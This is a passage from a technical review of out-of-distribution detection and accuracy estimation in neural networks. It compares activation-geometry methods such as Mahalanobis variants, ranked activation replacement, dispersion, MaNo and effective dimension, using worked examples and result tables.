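Janiak and colleagues found that subtracting the distance to the ID data as a whole helped most for models pretrained on other data but not fine-tuned on ImageNet. Such models probably keep many features unrelated to the ImageNet classes. An image that is unusual only in those features is far from both its class and the ID data as a whole, so the subtraction cancels much of the effect. For the 12 models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, the relative and ordinary distances both averaged an FPR95 of 37.2%. Accuracy was also a poor guide to detection, since a model more than ten points more accurate than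 another often detected OOD inputs no better.

### Replacing the size of every entry

Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, go further and keep only the order of the entries, not their sizes. They sort each training activation from largest to smallest and average the sorted lists to get an ID reference profile. For a new input, they replace the activation's largest entry with the largest reference value, its second largest with the second, and so on. If the reference is (6, 2, 1), the activation (1, 9, 3) becomes (1, 6, 2). The resulting activations all contain the same values, so they have the same norm and differ only in where those values appear.

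The modified activation goes through the classifier's final layer as usual. Guglielmo and Masana mainly score the result by its energy, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated class scores. This energy tends to be higher for familiar inputs.

| ImageNet model | Energy, original activations (AUROC / FPR95) | Energy, replaced activations (AUROC / FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.840 / 50.5% | 0.866 / 40.9% |
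| ConvNeXt-B | 0.594 / 93.3% | 0.849 / 45.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.724 / 88.5% | 0.815 / 55.2% |

Classification accuracy barely changed. On ResNet-50, an older method called SCALE did better, with an AUROC of 0.904, but it needs OOD images for tuning. SCALE multiplies an activation by a factor designed for activations with no negative entries. On ConvNeXt-B, where entries can be negative, its AUROC was only 0.652.

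The replacement also improved Mahalanobis distance more than dividing by the norm did. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 was 79.5% with the original activations, 72.9% after dividing by the norm and 50.0% after the replacement. For a Swin transformer trained on ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 52.4%, 38.9% and 37.6%, so the replacement had a much smaller advantage over dividing by the norm.

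Discarding the entries' sizes also removes some useful information. For the CIFAR-10 network, the average energy was 9.09 for familiar images and 5.96 for unfamiliar ones. After replacement, the averages were 8.67 and 6.66, so the gap shrank from 3.13 to 2.01. Detection still improved slightly on average because the scores became less spread out; the standard deviation for familiar images fell from 1.51 to 0.84. But the AUROC fell by about 3 points on house numbers, where the entry sizes were apparently more informative.

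Sorted profiles also show why a rule based on size may not transfer between networks. The largest entries were smaller for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones in the CIFAR-10 network, but larger on all five OOD datasets in the ImageNet ResNet-50.

### Which layer, and how many

For most detectors, the penultimate layer is the safest single choice. Guglielmo and Masana applied their replacement to each layer of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. An earlier layer did noticeably better only on CIFAR-10, and that layer was in the last residual block. Norms were an exception in the block-selection results, where they separated unfamiliar images best one block earlier.

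Earlier layers can still add information. *MM++* normalises the activation from each layer, joins them into one long vector and computes a single Mahalanobis distance. This can reveal unusual combinations of features that look ordinary at each layer separately. Suppose two features, one from each of two layers, both have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, so familiar images tend to be high on both or low on both. An image that is 1 above average on both features has a squared distance of 1.05, while an image that is 1 above average on the first and 1 below on the second has a squared distance of 20. Adding separate squared distances for the two layers would give 2 for both images.

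Hossain and colleagues always include the penultimate layer and choose the others using ID data alone. At each layer, they divide the entropy of the within-class variances by the number of dimensions. This entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank defined earlier. They select the layers where the normalized entropy drops most from the previous layer, on the theory that the network discards the most detail there.

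How much the second layer helped depended on the shift. These are AUROCs for ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-LT as the ID data:

| OOD data | Penultimate layer (Mahalanobis++) | Two layers (MM++) |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO (new classes) | 0.904 | 0.913 |
| OpenImage-O (new classes) | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| ImageNet-R (other artistic styles) | 0.872 | 0.888 |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur and other corruptions) | 0.749 | 0.844 |

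The penultimate layer contained most of the usable signal for new classes. An intermediate layer mainly helped with corrupted images, probably because later layers remove details such as noise and blur. The same pattern appeared with the full ImageNet as in-distribution data, where about two-thirds of the average gain came from one texture dataset.

Whether this sensitivity is desirable depends on the definition of OOD. Corrupted photographs of known classes are ID under the definition in *COOkeD*, so a detector that rejects more of them is worse by that standard.

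The AUROC rose when Hossain and colleagues added a second layer, fell with a third and rose again with more, but five layers were only slightly better than two. When they chose layers without requiring the penultimate one, the AUROC on ImageNet-C was 0.735, lower than the 0.749 for the penultimate layer alone.

The covariance estimate mattered at least as much as the layers. ViT-B/16 activations have 768 entries, so the covariance for two layers has nearly 1.2 million distinct values. Errors in the smallest variances are especially harmful because the score divides by them. *MM++* moves all the variances towards their average:

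S_new = (1 − γ)S + γ · (average variance) · I

where a standard formula determines γ from the ID data. With the same two layers, this raised the AUROC on ImageNet-C from 0.761 to 0.844.

X-Mahalanobis, which adds up scores from all layers, had a higher average AUROC on ImageNet than *MM++* (0.943 against 0.922). But X-Mahalanobis also fine-tunes the classifier, and its figures come from the original paper rather than a new run. The comparison therefore doesn't show that adding up scores from all layers is better than using one or two well-chosen layers.

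### Which detector for which shift

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They ranked the scores mainly by how many failures remain among accepted inputs, averaged over thresholds, rather than by AUROC. The scores that most often ranked at or near the top were:

| Network | Near OOD | Mid OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
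| VGG-13, a convolutional network | Energy, largest class score | CTM, fDBD, energy | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | No consistent winner | Kernel PCA error | Residual, ViM, pNML |

CTM compares an activation's direction with those of the class averages, fDBD measures the activation's distance to the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide combines energy with nearest neighbours. The kernel PCA error and Residual measure the part of an activation that the main patterns in the training data don't explain. ViM combines that part with the class scores, and pNML estimates how well a classifier could fit any label to the new input.

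For the convolutional network, class scores worked best on images close to the training data, and geometric scores became more useful as the images got less similar. Scores based on class probabilities were better than both at finding errors on in-distribution images.

Mahalanobis++ beat plain Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but it rarely reached the top group. On ImageNet models, it scored best in 34% of tests, more than any other method, while plain Mahalanobis distance scored best in 6%. A detector's ranking can therefore depend heavily on the benchmark, even when it improves on its predecessor in both.

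Someone deploying a model doesn't know which kind of shift will occur, so they can't look up the right column. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict a shortlist of good scores from eight measures of neural collapse in the trained network. They trained the predictor on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18s. Compared with always using CTM, the best score on the shortlist reduced the shortfall from the best possible score by 55% to 80%, but a user would still have to choose among about eight scores. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

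### Scoring text

A text classifier has classes and a penultimate layer, so the same formulas apply. A general language model has no classes, but we can fit a single Gaussian to the activations of ID prompts, as in the second term of the relative distance. This requires turning each prompt's token activations into one vector, commonly by taking the last token's activation or averaging over tokens. *AP-OOD* (2026), which Hossain and colleagues cite as an example of this work in language modelling, uses attention pooling instead.

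Averaging activations over tokens can easily make the detector measure prompt length, because a first token with massive activations affects the average much more in a short prompt than in a long one. If all the in-distribution prompts are long, any short prompt would look unfamiliar. Leaving the first token out of the average would help, but dividing the average by its norm wouldn't, because the first token also changes the average's direction.

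Another approach is to score how much an input's representation changes from layer to layer. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) does this because it argues that the final representations of mathematical answers are often too close together for distances to work, since different problems can share the same short answer. For example, if one input is 10, 20 and 30 from the ID average at three successive layers and another is 10, 45 and 30, their distances differ at the middle layer but match at the last. The changes have to be compared with those of ID inputs at the same layer, because massive activations also appear and disappear abruptly in familiar text.

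Sharma and colleagues' distance profiles for MMLU and MATH500 separated after layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that distances may carry a signal for flagging unfamiliar inputs. But each profile averages over 200 prompts, and averages can differ clearly even when the values for most individual prompts overlap. We would need the AUROC for single prompts, matched for length and format, to know whether the profiles could work as a detector.

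### Testing a whole batch

A difference too small to flag single inputs can still be enough to detect a shift in a batch. If a score has a standard deviation of 1 and its average is 0.2 higher for shifted inputs, the AUROC for single inputs is only about 0.56. But the average score over 1,000 independent inputs has a standard error of about 0.03, so a shift of 0.2 is more than six standard errors and easy to detect.

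The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions, so it can catch a shift that makes some norms larger and others smaller, which a test on averages would miss. It finds the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the share of ID scores and the share of new scores below the threshold.

*MAGDiff* (2023) applies such tests to a more detailed description of the activations. For each input, it multiplies the activations entering a layer by the weights they pass through to get a matrix of individual contributions. It then measures the distance from this matrix to the average matrix of each training class and tests whether these distances differ between the ID data and the new batch. The matrices depend on which neurons are active as well as on the overall norm, so they can reveal a shift that leaves the norm profile unchanged.

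Unlike single-input detectors, batch tests can be too sensitive when there is a lot of data. With a million inputs, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations in the average score would be ten standard errors, even though the individual inputs would barely change. The size of the difference is therefore more useful than its statistical significance for deciding whether to investigate.

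## Predicting accuracy and robustness from geometry

We can detect that a batch has shifted without knowing how many of its inputs the model gets wrong. Researchers have tried to predict performance from activations for two tasks, and a measurement that works for one can fail for the other. In accuracy estimation, we have one model and an unlabelled batch of shifted inputs, and we want the model's accuracy on that batch. In model selection, we have several models and only ID data, and we want to know which model will generalise best to data we haven't seen.

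### Equal distances, unequal accuracy

An obvious way to estimate accuracy is to measure how far a batch's activations lie from the training activations, and assume that accuracy falls as the distance grows. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of activations. The shifted data were CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and noise, to the test images at five severities.

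Two corrupted test sets were almost the same distance from the training data (223.4 and 224.0), but the network classified 61% of one set correctly and only 47% of the other. With a different measure of distance, accuracies were 67% and 48% at nearly equal distances.

This can happen because some directions don't affect a classifier's class scores. If the scores depend only on the first coordinate, moving every activation by 10 along the second changes no predictions, while moving them by 1 along the first could change many.

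### How far apart the predicted classes are

Xie, Wei and colleagues therefore look at distances within the shifted batch. They group the inputs by the class the model predicts and compute each group's average activation μ_j and the overall average μ. Their dispersion score is

dispersion = log [ Σ m_j ‖μ_j − μ‖² / (k − 1) ]

where m_j is the number of inputs in group j and k is the number of classes. Suppose a batch has two groups of 50 inputs, centred on (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The sum is 900, so the dispersion is 6.8. If a shift pulls the centres in to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the sum falls to 100 and the dispersion to 4.6. The formula adds up over inputs, so a batch ten times as large would score 2.3 higher with the same geometry. Comparisons therefore need batches of equal size.

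To predict accuracy from dispersion, we fit a straight line to a model's dispersions and accuracies on other shifted datasets that have labels. If the model is 50% accurate on a dataset with a dispersion of 10 and 90% accurate on one with a dispersion of 12, the line predicts 70% accuracy on a new, unlabelled batch with a dispersion of 11.

Studies usually measure the line's fit with R², the share of the variation in accuracy between datasets that the line explains. On CIFAR-10-C, dispersion had an average R² of 0.972 across three networks, compared with 0.874 for the Fréchet distance and 0.916 for the model's average confidence.

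When Xie and colleagues grouped the inputs with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the model's predictions, the fit was worse, especially with many classes. Using the true labels made almost no difference on corrupted images. The spread within each group was largely unrelated to the ResNet-50's error, although we might expect tighter groups to mean lower error.

To explain why dispersion works, they cite an upper bound on the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. For two equally common classes separated by a distance Δ, the bound is

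Bayes error ≤ 0.5 / (1 + 0.25Δ)

which is 25% at Δ = 4 and 12.5% at Δ = 12. But this limits the error of the best possible classifier, while we want the error of a classifier that is already fixed. It also uses the distance between the true classes, and without labels we have only the predicted ones.

Dispersion can mislead on adversarial images because it groups them by predicted rather than true label. When Xie, Wei and colleagues tested adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell because the images moved into the wrong groups, yet the groups moved further apart. Of the methods they compared on these images, dispersion predicted accuracy worst, and the same score computed with true labels predicted it best.

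### The norm of the output matrix

*MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) used the class scores instead of the activations. Apart from any bias, the size of a class's score is proportional to the penultimate activation's distance from the plane where that score is zero.

Their method, MaNo, converts each input's K class scores into non-negative numbers that add up to 1. It stacks these into a matrix Q with one row for each of the N inputs, and computes

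MaNo = ( Σ Q_ik⁴ / NK )^(1/4)

With three classes, a batch scores 0.76 if every row is (1, 0, 0), 0.68 if every row is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and 0.33 if every row is uniform. MaNo therefore measures confidence over the whole batch, and the paper proves that it falls as the average entropy of the predictions rises.

Networks are often confident and wrong, so much depends on how the method converts the scores. Softmax turns scores of 6, 3 and 0 into about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. When the network is uncertain on average over the batch, MaNo replaces the exponential in softmax with

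1 + q + q²/2

and subtracts the smallest result, which gives 0.76, 0.24 and 0 for the same scores. For a ResNet-18 on PACS, a set of objects in several visual styles, this raised R² from 0.541 to 0.827. On Office-Home, a similar set of everyday objects, it made no real difference. The polynomial has an odd side effect: it rises again for scores below −1, so a score of −6 gets more weight than a score of 3.

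The table gives R² values from *MANO*, averaged over three networks. The first three datasets contain corrupted images, and the last three contain images in different styles.

| Shifted data | Average confidence | Fréchet distance | Dispersion | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.916 | 0.874 | 0.972 | 0.996 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.981 | 0.855 | 0.939 | 0.993 |
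| PACS | 0.437 | 0.548 | 0.338 | 0.891 |
| Office-Home | 0.768 | 0.601 | 0.431 | 0.854 |
| DomainNet | 0.671 | 0.678 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

The 2023 paper reports values of 0.855 on PACS and 0.853 on Office-Home for a normalised version of dispersion, much higher than the results that suggest dispersion fails completely on changes of style. If normalisation explains the difference, dispersion is about as good as MaNo on Office-Home and only slightly worse on PACS. The choice between activations and outputs may then matter less than whether the method removes differences in scale.

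A high R² also doesn't guarantee that the line will work for a new kind of shift. To test this, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues fitted lines on ImageNet-C and applied them to ten unfamiliar corruptions of a newer ImageNet test set. The new data stayed close to the line for MaNo but followed a separate trend for dispersion and average confidence. The lines for those two measures would therefore have given biased estimates on the new data, even though they fitted ImageNet-C well.

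### Identical inputs with different labels

No method of this kind can work for every shift. Suppose a clinic runs the same 1,000 photographs of skin lesions through a classifier in two possible worlds. 90% of the classifier's predictions are correct in one world, but only 60% are correct in the other, where pathologists use a different criterion for borderline lesions.

The network never receives the correct labels, so its output matrix and its activations at every layer are identical in both worlds, as are the activations' norms, distances and dispersion. Any estimate computed from these quantities is therefore also the same in both worlds. An estimate of 75% would be wrong by 15 points in each, and any other estimate would be wrong by more than 15 points in one of them. In general, the worst-case error is at least half the gap between the two accuracies, and collecting more photographs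 or measuring more layers can't lower that minimum.

Considering only covariate shift rules out changes such as a new diagnostic criterion, but it doesn't solve the problem, because ID data only show how labels depend on inputs for the kinds of input they contain. Two labelling rules could agree on every photograph and disagree on drawings. A change from photographs to drawings would be covariate shift under either rule, but the network's accuracy on the drawings could be high under one and low under the other.

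### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

We have to assume something about the shift to rule out one of the two worlds. Assuming covariate shift is enough if every kind of input in the new batch also occurs in the labelled ID data. Suppose 80% of the ID photographs were taken by day and 20% at night, and the model classifies 95% of the day photographs and 70% of the night photographs correctly. Its ID accuracy is 90%. If half of a new batch was taken at night, we should expect 82.5% accuracy on that batch. Activations could help us tell the two groups apart. But we can't use this calculation for photographs of snow if the ID data contain none.

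Estimates based on confidence assume that the model stays calibrated under the shift, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. If it does, its average confidence is a good estimate of its accuracy.

MaNo relies on a looser version of this. It assumes that the new data contain the same classes as the training data, and that boundaries between classes run through regions with few inputs, so activations far from a boundary are usually on the correct side. It also assumes that errors in the class scores are limited and don't change the ranking of the classes much. Adversarial images that end up deep inside the wrong class violate these assumptions. Converting any score into an accuracy also requires assuming that a line fitted on old shifts holds for the new one.

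We can't check these assumptions from the unlabelled batch alone, because both worlds would produce the same batch. A small number of labels makes most of them unnecessary. If the true accuracy is 80%, labelling 100 randomly chosen inputs gives an estimate with a standard error of 4 points, whatever the shift. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues point out that collecting labels regularly is slow and expensive. Even an unreliable geometric estimate could therefore help us decide which batches to label first.

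### Compressed classes and transfer to new ones

To select a model, we need a measurement that we can make before any shifted data arrive. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for one by training many networks on CIFAR-10. They used five families of convolutional network, two optimisers, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on the training images and 88% to 95% on the test images.

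They then froze each network, trained a new linear classifier on its penultimate activations to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and used that classifier's accuracy to measure OOD performance. This tests whether the network's features are useful for recognising new classes when labelled examples are available. It doesn't test how well the original classifier performs on shifted inputs, so the results aren't forecasts of accuracy in deployment.

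Their main measurements come from asking how easily a linear boundary can separate the classes. They project the activations onto a random subspace and find the smallest number of dimensions, N, at which the classes remain separable at least half the time. For P classes,

N = P · D / [Ψ (1 + 1/R²)]

The effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions of variation within a class that matter for separating it from others. R is the spread of a class relative to its centre's distance from the origin. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate.

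If P = 2, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, reducing D from 10 to 5 reduces N from 11.1 to 5.6. A lower dimension therefore makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but networks with a lower dimension did worse on new classes.

On a conference poster, Chou and colleagues give the correlation between each ID measurement and accuracy on the new classes, across 16 combinations of architecture, optimiser and OOD dataset:

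| Measured on CIFAR-10 test images | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 |
| Mean distance between all activations | −0.17 | 0.92 |
| Mean distance within a class | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Effective dimension D | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Utility Ψ | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. Like the effective rank, it measures dimension but not how well the classes separate.

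In some settings, the networks with the best CIFAR-10 accuracy were consistently the worst on new classes. Distances between all activations were also an unreliable predictor, but distances within a class always correlated positively with performance on new classes. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, apparently an earlier version of the study, also reports that networks that compress their familiar classes more tend to generalise worse to new ones.

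Chou and colleagues suggest that a compressed network has specialised too much in the features that separate the classes it was trained on. This fits the earlier argument about feature collapse. But they didn't manipulate the dimension directly, so a training setting such as weight decay could be affecting both compression and transfer.

The measure is useful only for comparing trained networks with similar ID accuracy, because untrained networks have a very high dimension but generalise poorly. The relationship also didn't hold for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which keep their original labels and need no new classifier. ID test accuracy was the best predictor there, although it didn't always work.

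### Old and new ImageNet weights

Chou and colleagues also tested their rule on 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each with an older and a newer set of ImageNet weights. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. The rule predicts that the set with both higher dimension and higher utility will do better on new classes, and makes no prediction if the differences are too small or have opposite signs.

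For example, the newer weights of a small RegNet, a convolutional network, raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but reduced the effective dimension from 11.4 to 9.2. With a new linear classifier on top, accuracy fell from 40.4% to 23.0% at identifying aircraft models and from 54.0% to 40.5% at identifying car models.

Across nine datasets, the rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37%. The text mentions predictions for 15 architectures, but 126 comparisons correspond to 14. The poster lists a fifteenth, and including it would bring the total to 97 correct out of 135, or 72%.

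Most of this success doesn't require geometry. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), and the rule chose the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures. Its whole advantage comes from the other, a Wide ResNet, for which it correctly chose the newer weights. A better test would use models for which the rule's predictions vary more.

The rule was also right much less often for the three vision transformers (12 of 27 comparisons) than for the convolutional networks (80 of 99). Other geometric measurements, alone or in pairs, were right in 62% to 76% of cases, so effective dimension and utility have no clear advantage over simpler ones.

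The choice of weights mattered less when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the flower and car datasets. Both sets of weights led to similar final accuracy, though networks starting from the older weights sometimes learned faster at first. Geometry may therefore be more useful for choosing a network to freeze than one to fine-tune.

### Separation between classes under shift

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, measure how well a network separates its classes and treat that separation as a proxy for robustness. Instead of comparing activations, they compare the contributions that pass through individual weights. If neuron j has activation a_j and a weight w_ij connects it to neuron i, its contribution is w_ij a_j. They count a connection as significant when

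|w_ij a_j| > n · (sum of all contributions to neuron i)

where n is the number of inputs to the layer. For each class, they record how often each connection is significant. They then compare two classes using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. If a connection is significant for 90% of penguins and 50% of cheeseburgers, its KL divergence is 0.37. If the shares are equal, it is zero.

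If their code follows the printed formula, the measure mostly records whether each neuron's total input is negative, which may not be what they intend. For example, contributions of 2, −1 and 1 sum to 2 and give a threshold of 6, so no connection is significant. Contributions of −2, 1 and −1 give a threshold of −6, so all three are. In the last layer, the measure would be close to recording which class scores are negative.

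They compared ordinary ImageNet photographs with the restyled pictures in ImageNet-R. Mean separation between classes fell in all three trained networks:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.365 | 0.0635 | 83% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.227 | 0.0776 | 66% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.121 | 0.0335 | 72% |

Part of the fall in separation could come from the choice of classes. The ImageNet averages cover all 1,000 classes, while ImageNet-R has only 200, and Khaitan and Banerjee don't mention restricting the ImageNet averages to those 200. If the 200 classes are more alike than average, their separation would be lower even in ordinary photographs.

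Their measure does pass a useful control. On ImageNet, separation in InceptionV3 was only 0.008 before training and 0.012 after training on random labels, compared with 0.365 after normal training. Plain distances between activations failed the same control:

| Network | Mean distance between classes | Mean distance within a class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, untrained | 13.6 | 13.4 | 1.02 |
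| InceptionV3, random labels | 29.6 | 29.3 | 1.01 |
| InceptionV3, normal labels | 15.7 | 15.5 | 1.01 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 21.1 | 20.7 | 1.02 |
| ResNet-50, normal labels | 13.7 | 13.3 | 1.03 |
| ViT-B/32, untrained | 30.9 | 28.1 | 1.10 |
| ViT-B/32, normal labels | 24.3 | 18.1 | 1.34 |

The distance between classes was nearly twice as large in an InceptionV3 that had memorised random labels as in one trained normally. In ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, training with normal labels reduced the distance. Scale partly explains why this measure fails to pick out the normally trained networks. Dividing by the distance within a class puts both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 above their untrained versions, but it doesn't help for InceptionV3.

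Compressing the familiar classes makes them easier to separate, which Khaitan and Banerjee would read as a sign of robustness, but Chou and colleagues found that it is associated with poorer transfer to new classes. Both could be right, because ImageNet-R contains familiar classes in unfamiliar styles, while the transfer tests contain new classes and train a new classifier. A network that keeps only the features of its own classes might recognise a drawn penguin and still be a poor starting point for identifying aircraft.

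We don't yet know whether greater separation goes with better recognition of drawn penguins. Khaitan and Banerjee don't compare separation with accuracy across a large set of models. By their measure, ResNet-50 lost the least separation on ImageNet-R, but three networks are too few to establish a relationship with accuracy. A proper test would measure dozens of trained networks on the same 200 classes in ImageNet and ImageNet-R, and check whether separation predicts ImageNet-R accuracy better than ordinary ImageNet accuracy does.

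## Why the same geometry can go with different behaviour

Most uses of norm and distance profiles, including the use of separation between classes as a proxy for robustness, infer behaviour from geometry. But a model can be unreliable on OOD inputs even when its profile on them matches its ID profile, and it can be reliable when the profiles differ. Both happen in some very simple networks, though training makes some of these cases less likely than others.

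### Rotated activations

Suppose the last layer of a network has two entries, which serve directly as the scores for "cat" and "dog". A shift then turns every activation by 180°:

| | Familiar | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| Dogs | (0, 3) | (0, −3) |
| Norm of each | 3 | 3 |
| Distance between cats and dogs | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% |

A shifted cat scores −3 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", so the network classifies it as a dog. The norms and distances match exactly, but every prediction is wrong. A rotation at an earlier layer can do similar damage, as the random rotation after layer 23 of the Llama model did.

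Real shifts are unlikely to rotate all activations together, and a nearest-neighbour score, which compares shifted activations with stored ones, would detect this rotation because each shifted activation is at least 4.2 from every familiar one. But if the shift moved cats to (0, 3) and dogs to (3, 0), every shifted activation would coincide with a familiar one and every prediction would still be wrong. Without labels, no measurement of these activations could detect the swap, just as none could show which diagnostic criterion the pathologists had used.

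Some measures of similarity don't change under rotation by design. A popular one is centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, we run the same inputs through two networks, subtract the average activation from each set, and collect the inner products between activations in two matrices, K and L. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

CKA is 1 if the matrices are proportional. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) notes that rotating the activations or reordering the neurons has no effect on CKA, and that the denominator removes any overall scale. Ignoring these changes makes sense when comparing two networks, because a network with rotated activations can have correspondingly rotated weights in the next layer and produce the same outputs. When we compare two sets of inputs in one network, the next layer's weights stay the same, so a rotation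 that leaves CKA at 1 can still change the outputs.

### Rescaled units

Norms and distances can also change a lot without any effect on the outputs. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). We can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and get the same output for every input. Suppose a familiar input activates only the first of two units and an unfamiliar input activates only the second. Applying c = 10 to the second unit gives:

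| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| ID activation | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| OOD activation | (0, 1) | (0, 10) |
| OOD norm / ID norm | 0.5 | 5 |
| Distance between them | 2.2 | 10.2 |

The two networks make the same errors, so no rule that predicts reliability from the ratio of norms can be right for both. A detector that flags inputs with small activation norms as unfamiliar would flag the OOD input in the original network but accept it in the rescaled one.

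In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied how far this freedom extends in a two-layer linear network, which computes W₂W₁x from an input x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from h to Qh but leaves every output the same. They could even choose weights that solved a task perfectly and arranged the hidden activations of the training items in the shape of an elephant.

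Weight decay makes training favour some of these solutions over others, because it penalises squared weights. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights both have norm 1, rescaling the unit by 10 raises its penalty from 2 to about 100. Braun and colleagues prove that all optimal solutions with the smallest total squared weights have the same inner products between hidden activations. These inner products determine every norm and distance, so the solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the whole layer. They also show that a network needs such task-specific representations for its output to withstand noise in the weights, but not to generalise well or to withstand noise in the inputs. Simulations with nonlinear networks supported these results.

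By their formulas, the first layer of the smallest-weight solution gives zero weight to every input direction that the task doesn't use, so the new part of an unfamiliar input adds nothing to its activation. This is an extreme case of the shrinkage that Kang and colleagues describe. But if we minimise the size of the training activations and output weights instead, the first layer can respond in any way to directions absent from the training data. The training data then determine the whole ID profile but not the OOD profile.

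Real networks satisfy these conditions only roughly, and their scale depends on the training recipe, as it did for Müller and Hein's four transformers. The rescaling example is therefore a good reason not to reuse one model's threshold on another. It is a weaker objection to comparing ID and OOD profiles within one model, because the weights are the same for both and we can check on known shifts whether norms rise or fall. A transformer's residual stream also allows less rescaling than a ReLU layer. With RMSNorm, stretching one coordinate shrinks all the others, so the outputs usually change even if we shrink the weights applied to the stretched coordinate.

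Mahalanobis distance avoids the problem, because rescaling a unit also rescales the covariance S:

(Qh − Qμ)ᵀ (QSQᵀ)⁻¹ (Qh − Qμ) = (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ)

*Mahalanobis++* divides each activation by its norm before computing the score. This division can make two networks with identical outputs give the same image different scores.

### Small directions that decide the answer

A profile can also match because the change that causes the errors is too small to show up in it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two features of each input, an easy one that depended linearly on the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network classified both perfectly on new inputs, but in the penultimate layer the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

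If a shift erased the hard feature, which carries 5% of the total variance, and changed nothing else, accuracy on that feature would fall to the level of guessing. The average squared distance between activations is twice their total variance, so it would also fall by 5%, and a typical distance would fall by about 2.5%. Korun measured a larger drop in norm for novel prompts, and even that drop was rarely significant.

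Networks tend to learn easy features first, which explains part of the imbalance. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but didn't eliminate it. Lampinen and colleagues, who ran the original experiments, report similar imbalances in transformers and convolutional networks. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), they warn that many common analyses favour high-variance features and may neglect others that the computation depends on.

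*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) shows that CKA, a measure of similarity between sets of activations, can miss changes that reduce accuracy. The experiment deleted principal components from BERT's last-layer activations, smallest first, and measured a simple classifier's accuracy on what remained. CKA showed no detectable change until 97% of the components were gone, when accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance was 50%). Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other and measures the remaining distance, detected the change once about 85% were gone, when accuracy was 70%. CKA can be much more sensitive to the loss of large components. In artificial data from *Geometric Stability* (2026), removing only the largest one reduced CKA from 1 to 0.27.

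*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) argues that a good measure should be robust to the removal of low-variance components and sensitive to the removal of high-variance ones. That is reasonable for describing the overall shape of a representation, but less suitable for predicting errors, because the variance along a direction doesn't measure how much the later layers depend on it.

Mahalanobis distance gives much more weight than Euclidean distance to directions in which activations vary little within each class. If the hard feature normally places activations at +1 or −1 along such a direction, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each, an activation at 0 is ten standard deviations from both, which adds 100 to its squared distance from either class. But Mahalanobis distance gives just as much weight to low-variance directions that don't affect the answer.

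Choosing the useful directions is difficult without OOD data. Li and colleagues measured how much the choice matters by letting the detector use that data. They computed principal components from ID and OOD activations together and kept the number of components that worked best, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average across four ImageNet models. But in a small vision transformer, the 32 components that helped detect one collection of new classes made the detector worse on textures and nature photographs.

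### Detectors that measure something else

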